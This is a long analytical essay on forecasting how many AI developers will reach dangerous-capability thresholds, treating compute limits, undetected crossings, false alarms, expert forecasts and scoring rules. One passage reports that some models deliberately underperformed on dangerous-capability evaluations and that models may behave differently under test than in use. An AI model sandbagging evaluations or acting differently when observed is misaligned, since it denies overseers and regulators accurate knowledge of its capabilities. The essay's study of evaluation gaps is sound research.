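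The number of models is only an indirect measure of the number of developers. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from 12 developers, and OpenAI and Google account for 14 of them. At that ratio, 165 models would mean 60 developers. But both forecasts add each year's releases to a running total, so the same 12 companies could reach 165 with about 14 models each. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the drafters of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have duties for systemic risk. Epoch AI names forecasting the number of developers as a priority for later work.

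A count of models depends on what counts as one model, a difficulty that counting developers avoids. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that OpenAI published the required summary of training data for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers couldn't tell whether Sol was a separate model or a version of Luna.

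The estimates of training compute are also rough. Epoch AI considers its "confident" figures accurate to within a factor of 3, and its "speculative" ones to within a factor of 30. Six of the 33 models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, so any of them could be below the limit if its estimate is slightly too high.

All 12 developers on the list had passed the EU's limit before any model finished AISI's 32-step hacking test. By the end of May 2026, models from two of them could finish it. The limit hadn't changed, but the share of developers with the capability had been zero in 2025, so a forecaster who applied that share a year later would have predicted that none would reach it.

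### Capable models below the limit

The second part of the sum is harder to estimate, because few people keep records of small models. It also tends to grow as algorithms improve. Epoch AI cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. At those rates, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 after between 17 months and four years. A fixed compute limit would then miss developers that would previously have had to exceed it to reach the same ability.

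In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) used the scores of more than 5,000 open models on six benchmarks to measure how quickly small models have improved. The model size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. Puri warns that developers may have tuned some models to the benchmarks, which would exaggerate the trend.

Puri also used past cases to estimate the computing power needed to run disinformation, voice-cloning, deepfake and phishing campaigns. Ten older-generation data-centre chips would be more than enough for any of them. Lowering the limits would not solve the problem, because ordinary work such as training recommendation systems took more computing power than the campaigns did.

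This evidence is limited. Puri assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, can do these jobs well enough, which he admits nobody has fully proved. None of the campaigns is as demanding as taking over a corporate network. He also measured the size of models and the cost of running them, but the legal limits concern training, and a developer can train a small model for a very long time. For phishing, I expect the developers below the limit to outnumber those above it. For the 32-step test, I doubt that any developer below the limit had the capability by late 2026.

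Tools and modifications can add a capability with almost no training. Kumar and Manning acknowledge leaving out companies that modify someone else's model, for example by putting new software around it. EU guidelines, which Epoch AI cites, treat a modified model as a new one only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose a company takes an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations and uses another 10^24 to train it to write exploits. The count of models stays the same because the added training is only a thirtieth of the original. But if the original was below the hacking threshold and the new version is above it, the company belongs in the count of developers.

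The supply of compute still limits how many entrants could train such a model from scratch. If the largest run uses a tenth of the year's training compute, at most ten developers can each make a run of that size. Suppose the forecaster allows for the developers she already knows and concludes that there is room for at most ten entrants. This cap hardly changes the Poisson prior with a mean of six, which gave only a 4% chance of more than ten, but it removes 18% of the geometric prior's probability. The cap doesn't apply to companies that start from a published model, so she needs a separate estimate for those.

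## Correcting for crossings that are missed or not disclosed

All the forecasts so far are based on the assumption that the seven developers without a recorded crossing did not cross. But a crossing is recorded only if somebody tests the model, the test reveals the ability, and the result becomes public. If each of these has a 93% chance of happening, about 80% of real crossings are recorded, but if each has an 80% chance, only about half are.

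### How a crossing stays out of the record

The best-documented cause of a missed crossing is a test that stops too early. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of a set of short hacking tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. No model finished a 32-step simulated attack on a budget below 30 million, so a tester who stopped at 20 million would have recorded Mythos Preview as a failure. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a fixed limit most understates the capability of the models a forecaster most wants to know about.

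A test that is too easy has no tasks at the level of the threshold, so even a perfect score doesn't reveal a crossing. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's set of short hacking tasks, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. A test can also be too hard for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. When Mythos Preview first failed the simulated attack on industrial equipment, it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the equipment, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

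Poor tools have a similar effect. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, cites the testing organisation Apollo Research, which observed that models that fail without tools often succeed with better software around them. Models may also deliberately do badly. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, describe Apollo Research tests in which some models did this on evaluations of dangerous capabilities. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) also warns that models can behave differently under test than in use.

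Some models are used only inside the company that trained them. Until Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an outsider's record would have listed the company as not having crossed. Outsiders never learn of a crossing that stays secret for good, so they can't say how common such crossings are.

Finally, a developer may not test for the capability at all. An earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's safety index, reposted in Chinese as *AI安全指数*, found that only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities such as help with biological or cyber terrorism.

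### Putting missed crossings into the calculation

Let s be the detection rate, the share of real crossings that reach the record. If there are no false alarms, a developer appears in the record as having crossed with probability sθ. The probability of a particular record with k crossings among n developers is then

(sθ)^k × (1 − sθ)^(n − k).

This is the earlier formula with sθ in place of θ. Under a uniform prior, three recorded crossings among ten gave an estimate of 0.33. That figure now estimates sθ, so if s is 80%, the crossing rate is 0.33/0.8, or about 0.42. The expected number of crossings among the five pending developers rises from 1.67 to about 2.1. (These developers' windows are still open, so the fact that they have not crossed yet is a separate matter from a missed crossing.)

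The record probably contains mistakes too. A developer with no recorded crossing has in fact crossed with probability

(1 − s)θ / (1 − sθ).

Averaged over the posterior, the chance of a hidden crossing is 14% for each of the seven developers, so the expected total is about one. There is a 41% chance that none of the seven crossed, a 33% chance that one did, and a 26% chance that two or more did. As a check, moving one developer from the failures to the crossings in the original calculation gives 5/12, which is also 0.42.

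Including the hidden crossing raises the expected total among all fifteen developers from 4.7 to 6.1. For the agency that can inspect three more developers, the chance of having too few inspectors rises from 7.7% to 16%, before it deals with the hidden crossing.

However, the correction makes almost no difference to a forecast of recorded crossings, such as the one about AISI's published results. If the tests for the five pending outcomes also miss a fifth of real crossings, the expected number recorded is still 1.67. If testers improve and detect every crossing, that number rises to 2.1, although the developers are no more likely to cross. A forecaster who sees a jump in recorded crossings should therefore check whether the tests have changed.

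### False alarms

A test can also record a crossing that did not happen, for instance because the model cheated or had memorised the answer. If f is the chance of this for a developer that did not cross, the probability of a recorded crossing becomes

q = sθ + f(1 − θ),

and the probability of the whole record is q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k). With a detection rate of 80%, a false-alarm rate of 5% lowers the estimated crossing rate from 0.42 to 0.38. A false-alarm rate of 10% lowers it to 0.34, almost back to where it started.

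The two errors can cancel in the rate and still leave the wrong names on the list. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula for the chance that a positive result is correct, which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* calls the positive predictive value:

sθ / (sθ + f(1 − θ)).

With a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, about one in five recorded crossings is false if 34% of developers cross. If only 5% cross, about seven in ten recorded crossings are false.

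Epidemiologists often use a shortcut, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which subtracts the false-alarm rate from the observed share and divides the result by s − f. For three crossings in ten with no false alarms, it gives 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. The remaining difference from 0.42 comes from the uniform prior. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that some combinations of error rates give impossible answers. If the observed share is 30% and there are no false alarms, a detection rate below 30% implies that more than 100% of developers crossed. The Bayesian calculation avoids this because the prior keeps θ between 0 and 1, and because a lower underlying rate could produce three in ten by chance.

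Edwards and colleagues also show how much a small false-alarm rate can matter. Among 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 5.3% tested positive, but the corrected estimate was 2.4%. The correction used a false-alarm rate based on one mistake among only 32 people, and the corrected estimate had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. Nobody has even a small set of AI developers whose true abilities are known and against which the tests could be checked.

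### Precautionary declarations

A precautionary declaration, such as OpenAI's for GPT-5, means only that the developer can't rule out a crossing. Counting it as a crossing risks a false positive, but counting it as no crossing ignores evidence, since a company is presumably more likely to make such a declaration when its model is dangerous.

A forecaster can include the declaration as what it is, an uncertain observation. Suppose that two of the three recorded crossings are firm and the third is a precautionary declaration. Suppose also that 90% of developers that have crossed would make such a declaration, and 30% of those that haven't. The probability of the record is then proportional to

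θ^2 × (1 − θ)^7 × (0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ)).

With a uniform prior and no other errors, the developer that made the declaration has a 53% chance of having crossed. The estimated crossing rate is 0.29, compared with 0.33 if the declaration counts as a crossing and 0.25 if it counts as a non-crossing.

The 30% is hard to estimate because companies rarely establish afterwards whether the model had the capability. OpenAI did so for Astra within a month, but that is one case, and OpenAI was judging its own model. Companies also have less reason to investigate once safeguards are in place, so many precautionary declarations may never be confirmed or refuted. The figure will also differ between companies, because a cautious developer has high detection and false-alarm rates, while a careless one may have low rates of both.

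None of this applies if the question is how many developers will make a declaration. A precautionary declaration then counts in full, if the question's wording allows it.

### How detection depends on the tests

A single detection rate treats all crossings as equally easy to find. Bova and colleagues model how the chance of detection depends on a system's ability and on where the tests are. They place danger on a single scale, y, with tests at every level. A system has a true level, y_t, which rises over time. Tests above that level always fail, so the model has no false alarms. Below it, tests detect the danger at a rate r(y), the test sensitivity, and the tester's estimate is the highest level that any test detects. The probability that this estimate is no higher than a given level y is

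exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y_t.

If y is the threshold, this is the chance of having missed a crossing. When the sensitivity r is the same everywhere, the chance simplifies to e^(−rd), where d is how far the system is past the threshold. With a sensitivity of 0.5, testers would miss 61% of systems that are one unit past the threshold and 8% of those that are five units past it. The estimate of the system's danger also settles at about 1/r below the true value, which is two units in this example.

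In the main example, the danger scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and danger rises by one unit per period. A tester with high sensitivity detects the crossing half a period late on average. A tester with a quarter of that sensitivity takes 1.5 periods and has just under a 10% chance of never detecting it.

Bova and colleagues then cut the sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if nobody had funded harder tests. The chance of missing the crossing altogether rises to about 10% for the better tester and 40% for the worse one. The worse tester's average delay falls to 1.27 periods, but only because the average excludes crossings that are never detected. If the threshold is in the poorly tested range, each tester has more than an 80% chance of missing the crossing.

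The error also depends on which levels of danger go untested. If testers concentrate on high levels and neglect lower ones, they get little warning before a system crosses the threshold. If they test only slightly above the level they believe systems have reached, their estimate falls further and further behind. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between the two approaches. They also simulate competition between companies that gradually reduces spending on new tests. The estimate looks accurate at first because the early tests were good, but the error grows quickly once systems exceed what the tests can measure.

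These results are theoretical, with illustrative numbers and no case study, and Bova and colleagues say that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. One assumption, that failing one test is no evidence about the chance of passing another, seems especially doubtful. A low token limit can make a model fail every hard test, so adding more tests under the same limit would help less than the formula implies.

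Despite these objections, the model is probably right that the systems testers miss are mostly those that have only just crossed the threshold. A detection rate estimated from leaders such as Anthropic and OpenAI, whose systems were well past earlier thresholds when others tested them, is therefore likely to be too high for correcting the count of followers.

A follow-up, *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025), simulates testers who can't afford a full set of tasks and drop the hardest first. The threshold is the ability to complete tasks that take a person about two weeks. If the testers add up a score weighted by difficulty, they detect the crossing late or not at all. If they instead estimate ability by fitting a curve that relates success to task length, the delay disappears, even with large budget cuts. The comparison favours the curve, though, because the simulated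 systems' success rates follow a curve of the same kind.

### Why silence is not random

Crossings seem more likely to go unrecorded at some developers than at others, although the corrections above assume the same likelihood for all. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers in July. Three got a B− or better for sharing information and a C+ for assessing risks. The other six got a D+ or worse for both, so the developers that disclose least also seem to do the least to look for dangerous capabilities.

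Suppose six of the ten developers in the invented example published test results, which showed that three of the six had crossed, and the other four published nothing. If the published results are correct, the share of the ten that crossed is at least 30%, if none of the other four did, and at most 70%, if all four did. Narrowing this range requires further assumptions.

*Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) applies the same reasoning to people who had not been tested for the virus. It narrows the range by assuming that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, which was credible because doctors mostly tested people with symptoms. For the developers, the same assumption lowers the upper limit from 70% to 50%. If between 10% and 40% of the negative results were also wrong, as the paper assumed for the virus, the limits become 33%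 and 70%.

It is less clear that the assumption holds for AI. It fits if testers choose the most capable developers and the developers that disclose nothing are mostly small companies with nothing to report, but not if a developer stays silent because of what it found. For example, a company that expects export restrictions like those on Mythos has a reason not to disclose its results.

Analyzing the published results can't show which of these explanations is right. *Missing data in ecology* notes that when the chance of a value being missing depends on the value itself, the available methods typically need untestable assumptions. Assuming that the silence is unrelated to the outcome is no safer, because *What impact do assumptions about missing data have on conclusions?* points out that this can't be tested either. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman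 and Carpenter, 2020) says that statistical adjustment for people choosing whether to take part requires strong assumptions.

The forecaster can state the assumption as a number and vary it. *Sensitivity Analysis for Not-at-Random Missing Data in Trial-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* multiplies the value expected for the missing cases by a factor, c. If the crossing rate among the six developers that published is one half, and the four silent developers are half as likely to have crossed (c = 0.5), the expected number of hidden crossings is one. It rises to two if the silent developers are equally likely to have crossed (c = 1) and to three if they are 1.5 times as likely (c = 1.5).

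Other evidence can make some values of c more plausible than others. Almost all leading developers publish scores on general tests such as programming, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so a developer that publishes nothing about hacking may still have revealed roughly how capable its models are. Evaluators can also test some of these developers' models without their cooperation. DeepSeek got a failing grade in the July index, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports, but it publishes its models' weights, and AISI has tested them. The harder cases are closed developers that publish little. Testing even a few of these, picked at random, would improve the estimate of c more than many further results from companies that volunteer.

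### Reporting a range of detection rates

Since nobody knows the detection rate, a forecast should show results for several possible rates. The table does this for the original record of three crossings among ten developers, assuming a uniform prior and no false alarms.

| Detection rate | Estimated crossing rate | Expected hidden crossings among the seven | Expected crossings among the five pending | Chance of four or five |
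|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 | 0 | 1.67 | 7.7% |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.4 | 1.85 | 11% |
| 80% | 0.42 | 1.0 | 2.08 | 16% |
| 60% | 0.54 | 2.5 | 2.70 | 32% |
| 50% | 0.61 | 3.3 | 3.03 | 41% |

The record is only weak evidence for choosing between the rows. It is 1.6 times as probable with a detection rate of 60% as with one of 100%, and even that difference comes from the uniform prior. Under that prior, the expected number of crossings is more than three, and a lower detection rate would help explain the shortfall. A forecaster who needs a single answer can spread probability over the detection rates. If 60%, 80% and 100% are equally likely before the record is considered, the chance of four or five crossings is 20%.

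As with the prior, the forecaster should choose the range of detection rates in advance and justify both ends. For a threshold based on the 32-step test, the top might be the rate expected if AISI tests every serious developer with at least 100 million tokens per attempt. The bottom might be the rate expected if some closed developers never submit a model. It also helps to report the detection rate at which a decision would change. If the agency will hire more inspectors once its chance of having too few exceeds 25%, it should do so when it believes that fewer than about two thirds of real crossings reach the record.

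## Using expert judgement and scoring the forecast

Someone who follows the industry closely may find it odd to give five well-known companies the same chance of crossing. The main alternative is to estimate each pending developer's chance separately, using everything known about that developer, and then add up the chances.

### Adding up forecasts for named developers

Suppose an expert gives the five pending developers in the invented example chances of 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The expected number of crossings is their sum, 2.0, whether or not the developers influence one another. The probability of each possible number does depend on that. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none crosses is

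0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.040.

The chances of the other totals are easiest to calculate by adding one developer at a time. The first developer alone gives a 0.2 chance of no crossing and a 0.8 chance of one. The second has a 0.6 chance of crossing, so the chance of exactly one crossing between the two is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.44. Continuing down the list produces the Poisson-binomial distribution, which is a binomial that allows a different chance for each developer. Its variance is the sum of p(1 − p) over the developers, here 0.86. Five developers with a chance of 0.4 each would have the same mean but a variance of 1.2, because a developer at 0.8 or 0.1 is more predictable than one at 0.4.

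The forecast is narrow only because it assumes the five chances are exactly right. An expert can be wrong about all five in the same direction, most obviously by misjudging how hard the threshold is to reach. Suppose she thinks the threshold is equally likely to be easier or harder to reach than it looks. If it is easier, the chances are 0.95, 0.85, 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15, and if it is harder, they are 0.65, 0.35, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. Each developer's average chance is the same as before, but the distribution of the number of developers who reach the threshold is wider.

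| Further crossings | Named developers, independent | Named developers, difficulty uncertain | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 9.3% | 18.1% |
| 1 | 25.4% | 26.9% | 30.2% |
| 2 | 42.4% | 29.8% | 27.5% |
| 3 | 23.2% | 23.5% | 16.5% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 9.4% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.3% |

The agency has inspectors for three more developers, and its chance of having too few inspectors rises from 5% to 10.5%. Causes that affect several developers at once, such as a published training method, widen the forecast in the same way.

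### Published forecasts for single developers

Most real forecasts of this kind cover one developer at a time. In October 2026, FutureSearch (2026) gave about a 31% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one of its thresholds for machine-learning research before the end of 2027. It noted that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists the critical levels for both automating and accelerating such research as not reached. FutureSearch gives no method next to the figure, but a machine probably produced it, since *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes FutureSearch as forecasting software built around AI models.

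People betting on a similar question were more confident. Manifold's *When will a Google AI system achieve an "Autonomy level 1"*, a market with very little money in it, gave a 55% chance of this by the end of 2027, apparently in the second half of 2025. Metaculus' *When will Google first report that an AI system has reached* (2025) had median dates in February 2029 for two of Google's levels, which implies a chance below 50% by the end of 2027. These figures are hard to compare because they come from different dates and may not refer to quite the same levels.

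Very few people have answered such questions. The Google question had six forecasters in October 2025. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025), about weapons, had three, and *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025), about AI research, had two. The only forecaster on Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025) predicted April 2026 for the High level in biology and chemistry. Metaculus still showed that date in October 2025, two months after OpenAI began treating GPT-5 as High as a precaution. Either the forecaster had not returned to the question or didn't count the precaution as a report.

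FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* (2026) comes closer to a forecast that can be summed across developers. It gives median dates for six new companies' first frontier models, ranging from April 2031 for Safe Superintelligence to June 2039 for AMI Labs, with a wide interval around each. Linear interpolation between the published dates gives an expected 2.2 of the six companies with a frontier model by the end of 2031 and, if the companies' outcomes are independent, a 6% chance that none will have one.

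The true chance that none of the newcomers catches up is probably higher. The article argues that investors in these companies are in effect betting that language models will stop improving. If they do stop, several newcomers could catch up together, but otherwise perhaps none will. FutureSearch's counting rule partly offsets this effect, because a company that releases models counts only if it ranks in the top five on a recognised index, and each company that enters the top five displaces another. Since the standard for the top five moves as the leading models improve, the total is weak evidence of how many of the six will reach a fixed level of danger.

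### Published forecasts of a number

A few forecasters have predicted a count directly. In May 2023, dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred (2023) asked Metaculus users *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* When 27 people had answered, the median was 5.2, with half of the probability between 3.8 and 7.0. By November 2025, 67 people had answered and the median was 6. Searches found no record of how the question resolved.

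Metaculus' *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024) has the most useful form because it gives a probability for each range. Its 24 forecasters put a 49% probability on zero or one new company becoming a leader within two years of its founding, 36% on two or three, 10.5% on four or five, and about 4% on more. A distribution like this could replace the invented prior for entrants, although leading the field is not the same as having a dangerous capability.

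How a forecast defines a leading lab matters a great deal. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool*, warns that a fixed list can miss a newcomer or an important Chinese company. His group instead counts any lab that in the past two years has trained a model within a factor of 100 of the largest at the time. Epoch AI lists 12 developers with a model above 10^25 operations, and most would probably qualify. Twelve is twice the Metaculus median for "frontier labs", but Metaculus used a different definition, so the gap isn't evidence that its forecasters were wrong.

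The Forecasting Research Institute asked biologists and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused biological catastrophe if AI matched a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. *AI and Biological Risk* reports that the biologists' median rose from 0.3% to 1.5%, and the superforecasters' from 0.38% to 0.7%. These answers help to estimate the harm that may follow once a developer reaches a dangerous capability, but not how many developers will reach it.

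### The forecasters' record

FutureSearch has graded some of its own forecasts. In June 2026, it expected Google to release Gemini 3.5 Pro around 1 July, with an 80% interval ending on 6 August. Google scrapped and rebuilt the underlying model instead. FutureSearch's *Google in the Post-Jeff Dean, Post-Demis Hassabis Era* (2026) then forecast Gemini 4 for June 2027, with an 80% interval starting in March 2027. Google released Gemini 4 on 13 October 2026, five months before the interval began. The article describes its numbers as lightly modified output from FutureSearch's system.

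Two misses are too few to judge how good the system is, and it has done well elsewhere. FutureSearch (2026) reports that the system was leading Metaculus' summer 2026 tournament for automated forecasters. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimates that in July 2026 the best AI forecasters would have scored about 31 on a Metaculus scale where the top professionals scored 36.

Claims that AI systems already match the best human forecasters deserve more suspicion. Many rest on questions whose answers were already known at the time of the test, and *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that those answers can leak into the system's research. In a test on 177 Metaculus questions, a language model had an average squared error of 0.0934, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd. But the researchers had statistically rescaled only the model's forecasts, and without rescaling its error was 0.0999.

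Human experts don't have a strong record on AI either. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from non-experts' forecasts or from past failed predictions. Most of those predictions were informal and vague, so the analysis is weak evidence about how well an expert would answer a precise question about the next year or two.

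Good forecasters also disagree about dangerous capabilities. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* quotes a Google DeepMind paper that used forecasts from the Swift Centre, whose forecasters have strong records, and found "substantial disagreement between individual forecasters" on every hypothetical. If one expert expects no crossings and another expects four, a confident forecast of two would hide both views. Averaging their full probability distributions is better because the wider forecast that results reflects their disagreement.

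### Combining judgement with the record

An expert can add to the record of how often developers have crossed because she knows which pending developers are strong. But she has almost certainly seen the record, so combining her judgement with it risks counting the same outcomes twice. Suppose she studies the ten outcomes and arrives at Beta(4, 8), the same posterior as the earlier calculation. If the forecaster mistakes this for a prior and updates it on the ten outcomes again, the result is Beta(7, 15), and the chance of four or five further crossings falls from 7.7% to 5.5% without any new evidence.

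The cleanest solution is to ask the expert for her estimate before she sees the record. If she expects 40% of such developers to cross, and gives that estimate the weight of five known outcomes, her prior is Beta(2, 3). Updating on the ten outcomes gives Beta(5, 10), with a mean of one third. Asking first is rarely possible with real companies, because their results have been in the news.

If the expert has already seen the record, the forecaster can take the overall level from the data and use her judgement only for the differences between developers. Cutting each developer's odds by a third changes the probabilities she gave to 0.73, 0.50, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.07, which add up to 1.66, almost exactly the beta-binomial mean. Repeating this adjustment for each plausible crossing rate and averaging the results preserves the uncertainty about the rate. But this method leaves out any good reason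 she has to think the pending developers are stronger than the known ones.

A simpler option is to average the two distributions. With equal weights, the beta-binomial and the expert's wider forecast give a 14% chance of no further crossing and a 9% chance of four or five. If two forecasters have read the same news, averaging their forecasts doesn't count that news twice and make the result narrower.

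Combining forecasts can help even when one of them is worse. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did slightly worse than the market consensus on one set of questions, yet combining its forecasts with the consensus beat the consensus alone. That result doesn't concern counts of developers, so it gives little guidance on what weights to use here. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers relative to skilled forecasters who know less about AI. Equal weights are a reasonable default until someone has scores that justify different ones.

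Agreement between a model and its makers is also weaker evidence than it looks. In March 2025, Epoch AI asked 13 of its staff to forecast two inputs to its projection of large models, and used their forecasts to help design the projection's scenarios. The scenarios roughly matched the staff's average forecast, but the two weren't independent, and the staff presumably already knew the trends behind the projection. A forecaster who averaged the staff's view with the projection would give those trends extra weight.

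The expert should also estimate the total directly. If her probabilities for the five developers add up to 2.0 but she expects three to reach the capability, she needs to work out which answer she believes. FutureSearch reports that you can predict how accurate an AI agent's forecasts are from how much they have to change to become consistent with one another.

### Scoring a count

Once the window closes, the forecaster can score each distribution by the probability it gave to the number of developers that actually reached the capability. The log score is the natural logarithm of that probability. It is zero or below, and closer to zero is better. Statisticians call this rule proper because a person gets the best expected score by reporting exactly what she believes.

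| Forecast | Score if one crosses | Score if four cross |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial | −1.20 | −2.75 |
| Binomial at 0.3 | −1.02 | −3.56 |
| Named developers, independent | −1.37 | −3.06 |
| Named developers, difficulty uncertain | −1.31 | −2.36 |
| Average of the beta-binomial and the row above | −1.25 | −2.54 |

The binomial in the table fixes the crossing rate at the observed 30%. If four developers cross, the beta-binomial scores better by 0.81, because it gave that outcome a probability of 0.064 and the binomial gave it only 0.028. If one crosses, the binomial scores slightly better, because it put more probability near the middle. A forecaster who ignores uncertainty about the rate will often score a little better and occasionally much worse.

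An equal average of two forecasts gives the actual outcome at least half the probability that the better forecast gave it. Its log score is therefore at most 0.69 below the better forecast's, so averaging limits the loss from not knowing in advance which forecast is better.

If four developers cross, the log score gives a forecast no credit for having put most of its probability on three. The ranked probability score does give credit for being close. For each possible number of crossings, it takes the forecast probability of that many or fewer, subtracts 1 if that many or fewer occurred and 0 if not, and squares the result. The score is the sum of these squares, and lower is better. If four cross, the beta-binomial scores 1.69 and the binomial 1.95. If one crosses, they score 0.36 and 0.28. In each case, the log score favours the same forecast as the ranked probability score.

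Forecasts for named developers need a separate score, because a forecast can get the count right but be wrong about which developers cross. Suppose two of the five cross. The count forecast gets the same score whichever two they are. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each developer's forecast chance and the outcome (1 for a crossing, 0 for none). It is 0.07 if the two are those the expert rated most likely to cross, and 0.51 if they are those she rated least likely. A regulator deciding where to send inspectors should care about this score at least as much as the score for the count.

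### A test on past data

A forecaster can test the method before a new window closes by applying it to an earlier level whose window has already closed. She fixes the list of developers known at the start of that window, forecasts using only what was known then, and looks up the outcomes afterwards. Public data allow only part of this test.

The limit of 10^25 training operations is easier to use than a capability, because outsiders can estimate compute without testing a model. Manifold's *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* gives a starting list of frontier labs as of 28 April 2023: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. It adds that others, including Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face, would join the list if they increased their training compute about tenfold.

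At least four of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, including xAI, were missing from this starting list of eight. No prior for the crossing rate could have made up the difference, because even a forecast that all eight would cross would have been four short. At least in this case, unknown entrants mattered more than the details of the beta-binomial.

Scoring the eight by themselves is harder because Epoch AI searched for some developers' models more thoroughly than others'. It exhaustively reviewed the recent releases of seven companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, but looked only briefly at other organisations in its database. To find models from lesser-known labs, it looked for benchmark scores at least as good as those of the weakest models known to be above the limit. This search could have missed a large model with poor scores, so a developer's absence from the list isn't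 firm evidence that it stayed below the limit.

*AI and Biological Risk* quotes forecasting platform estimates that, by the end of 2025, there was a 65% chance OpenAI would report a High level for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and a 37% chance Anthropic would announce a system at its comparable level. When the post appeared, OpenAI had already taken precautionary measures for GPT-5, and Anthropic had done so for Claude Opus 4. Much of the remaining doubt was probably about whether a precaution counted as such a report or announcement.

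Both developers crossed if precautions count, and neither did otherwise. Multiplying the platforms' figures as if they were independent gives 24% for two crossings, 22% for none and 54% for exactly one, which could happen only if the two questions treated precautions differently. A uniform prior, which gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third, would have scored −1.10. That is better than the score from the platforms' figures, which is −1.42 if both crossed and −1.51 if neither did. The platforms had not claimed that the outcomes were independent. The error came from combining their forecasts without allowing for the uncertainty about precautions, which affected both.

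A full test of a capability would need results for every developer on a list fixed in advance, including the failures, with the same test and token allowance throughout. AISI's published results on its 32-step attack come closest, but they cover only the developers that AISI chose to test and report. The test would also need forecasts archived before the outcomes. A person choosing a prior for 2023 today already knows that xAI succeeded and can't forget it, and a language model can't exclude what it learned from its training data.

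### Why a few correlated cases are not enough

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Checking this takes many cases. Suppose she gives ten 90% intervals and all of them contain the outcome. The chance of this is 35% if each interval really has a 90% chance of containing the outcome, and 11% if each has only an 80% chance. The result is therefore only about three times as likely if she is well calibrated as it is if she is overconfident by that amount.

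Finding out which of two reasonable forecasts is better takes even longer. If the beta-binomial in the running example is right, it beats the binomial at 0.3 by an average of only 0.04 in log score, while the difference in a single window has a standard deviation of about 0.3. It would take over 250 independent windows for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error.

Developers in the same window are not independent cases. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, then n developers provide about as much information about the average as

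n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, fifteen developers are worth 1.9 independent cases, and a thousand would still be worth slightly less than two. A shared event such as a training pause could make every developer's forecast look too high at once, and counting that as fifteen separate errors would be a mistake. FutureSearch's two misses are linked as well, since both concerned Google and the lesson of the June delay influenced the August forecast.

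More forecast windows would help, but short and frequent ones may reward forecasters who underestimate rare events. Sempere gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. It takes 50 years to occur on average, and until it does, people who say almost 0% have the better record. Under the log score, a forecaster who says 2% loses about 0.02 in each year without the catastrophe. One who says exactly 0% loses nothing until it occurs, and then gets a score of minus infinity.

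Forecasts can also change the outcome they predict. If an agency reads that four developers will probably reach the capability and persuades two of them to stop, the forecast will score worse even though it may have been right when it was made. The forecaster can reduce this problem by stating which policies she assumes and publishing a second forecast that assumes the government intervenes. When the forecast period ends, only the forecast whose conditions were met can be scored.
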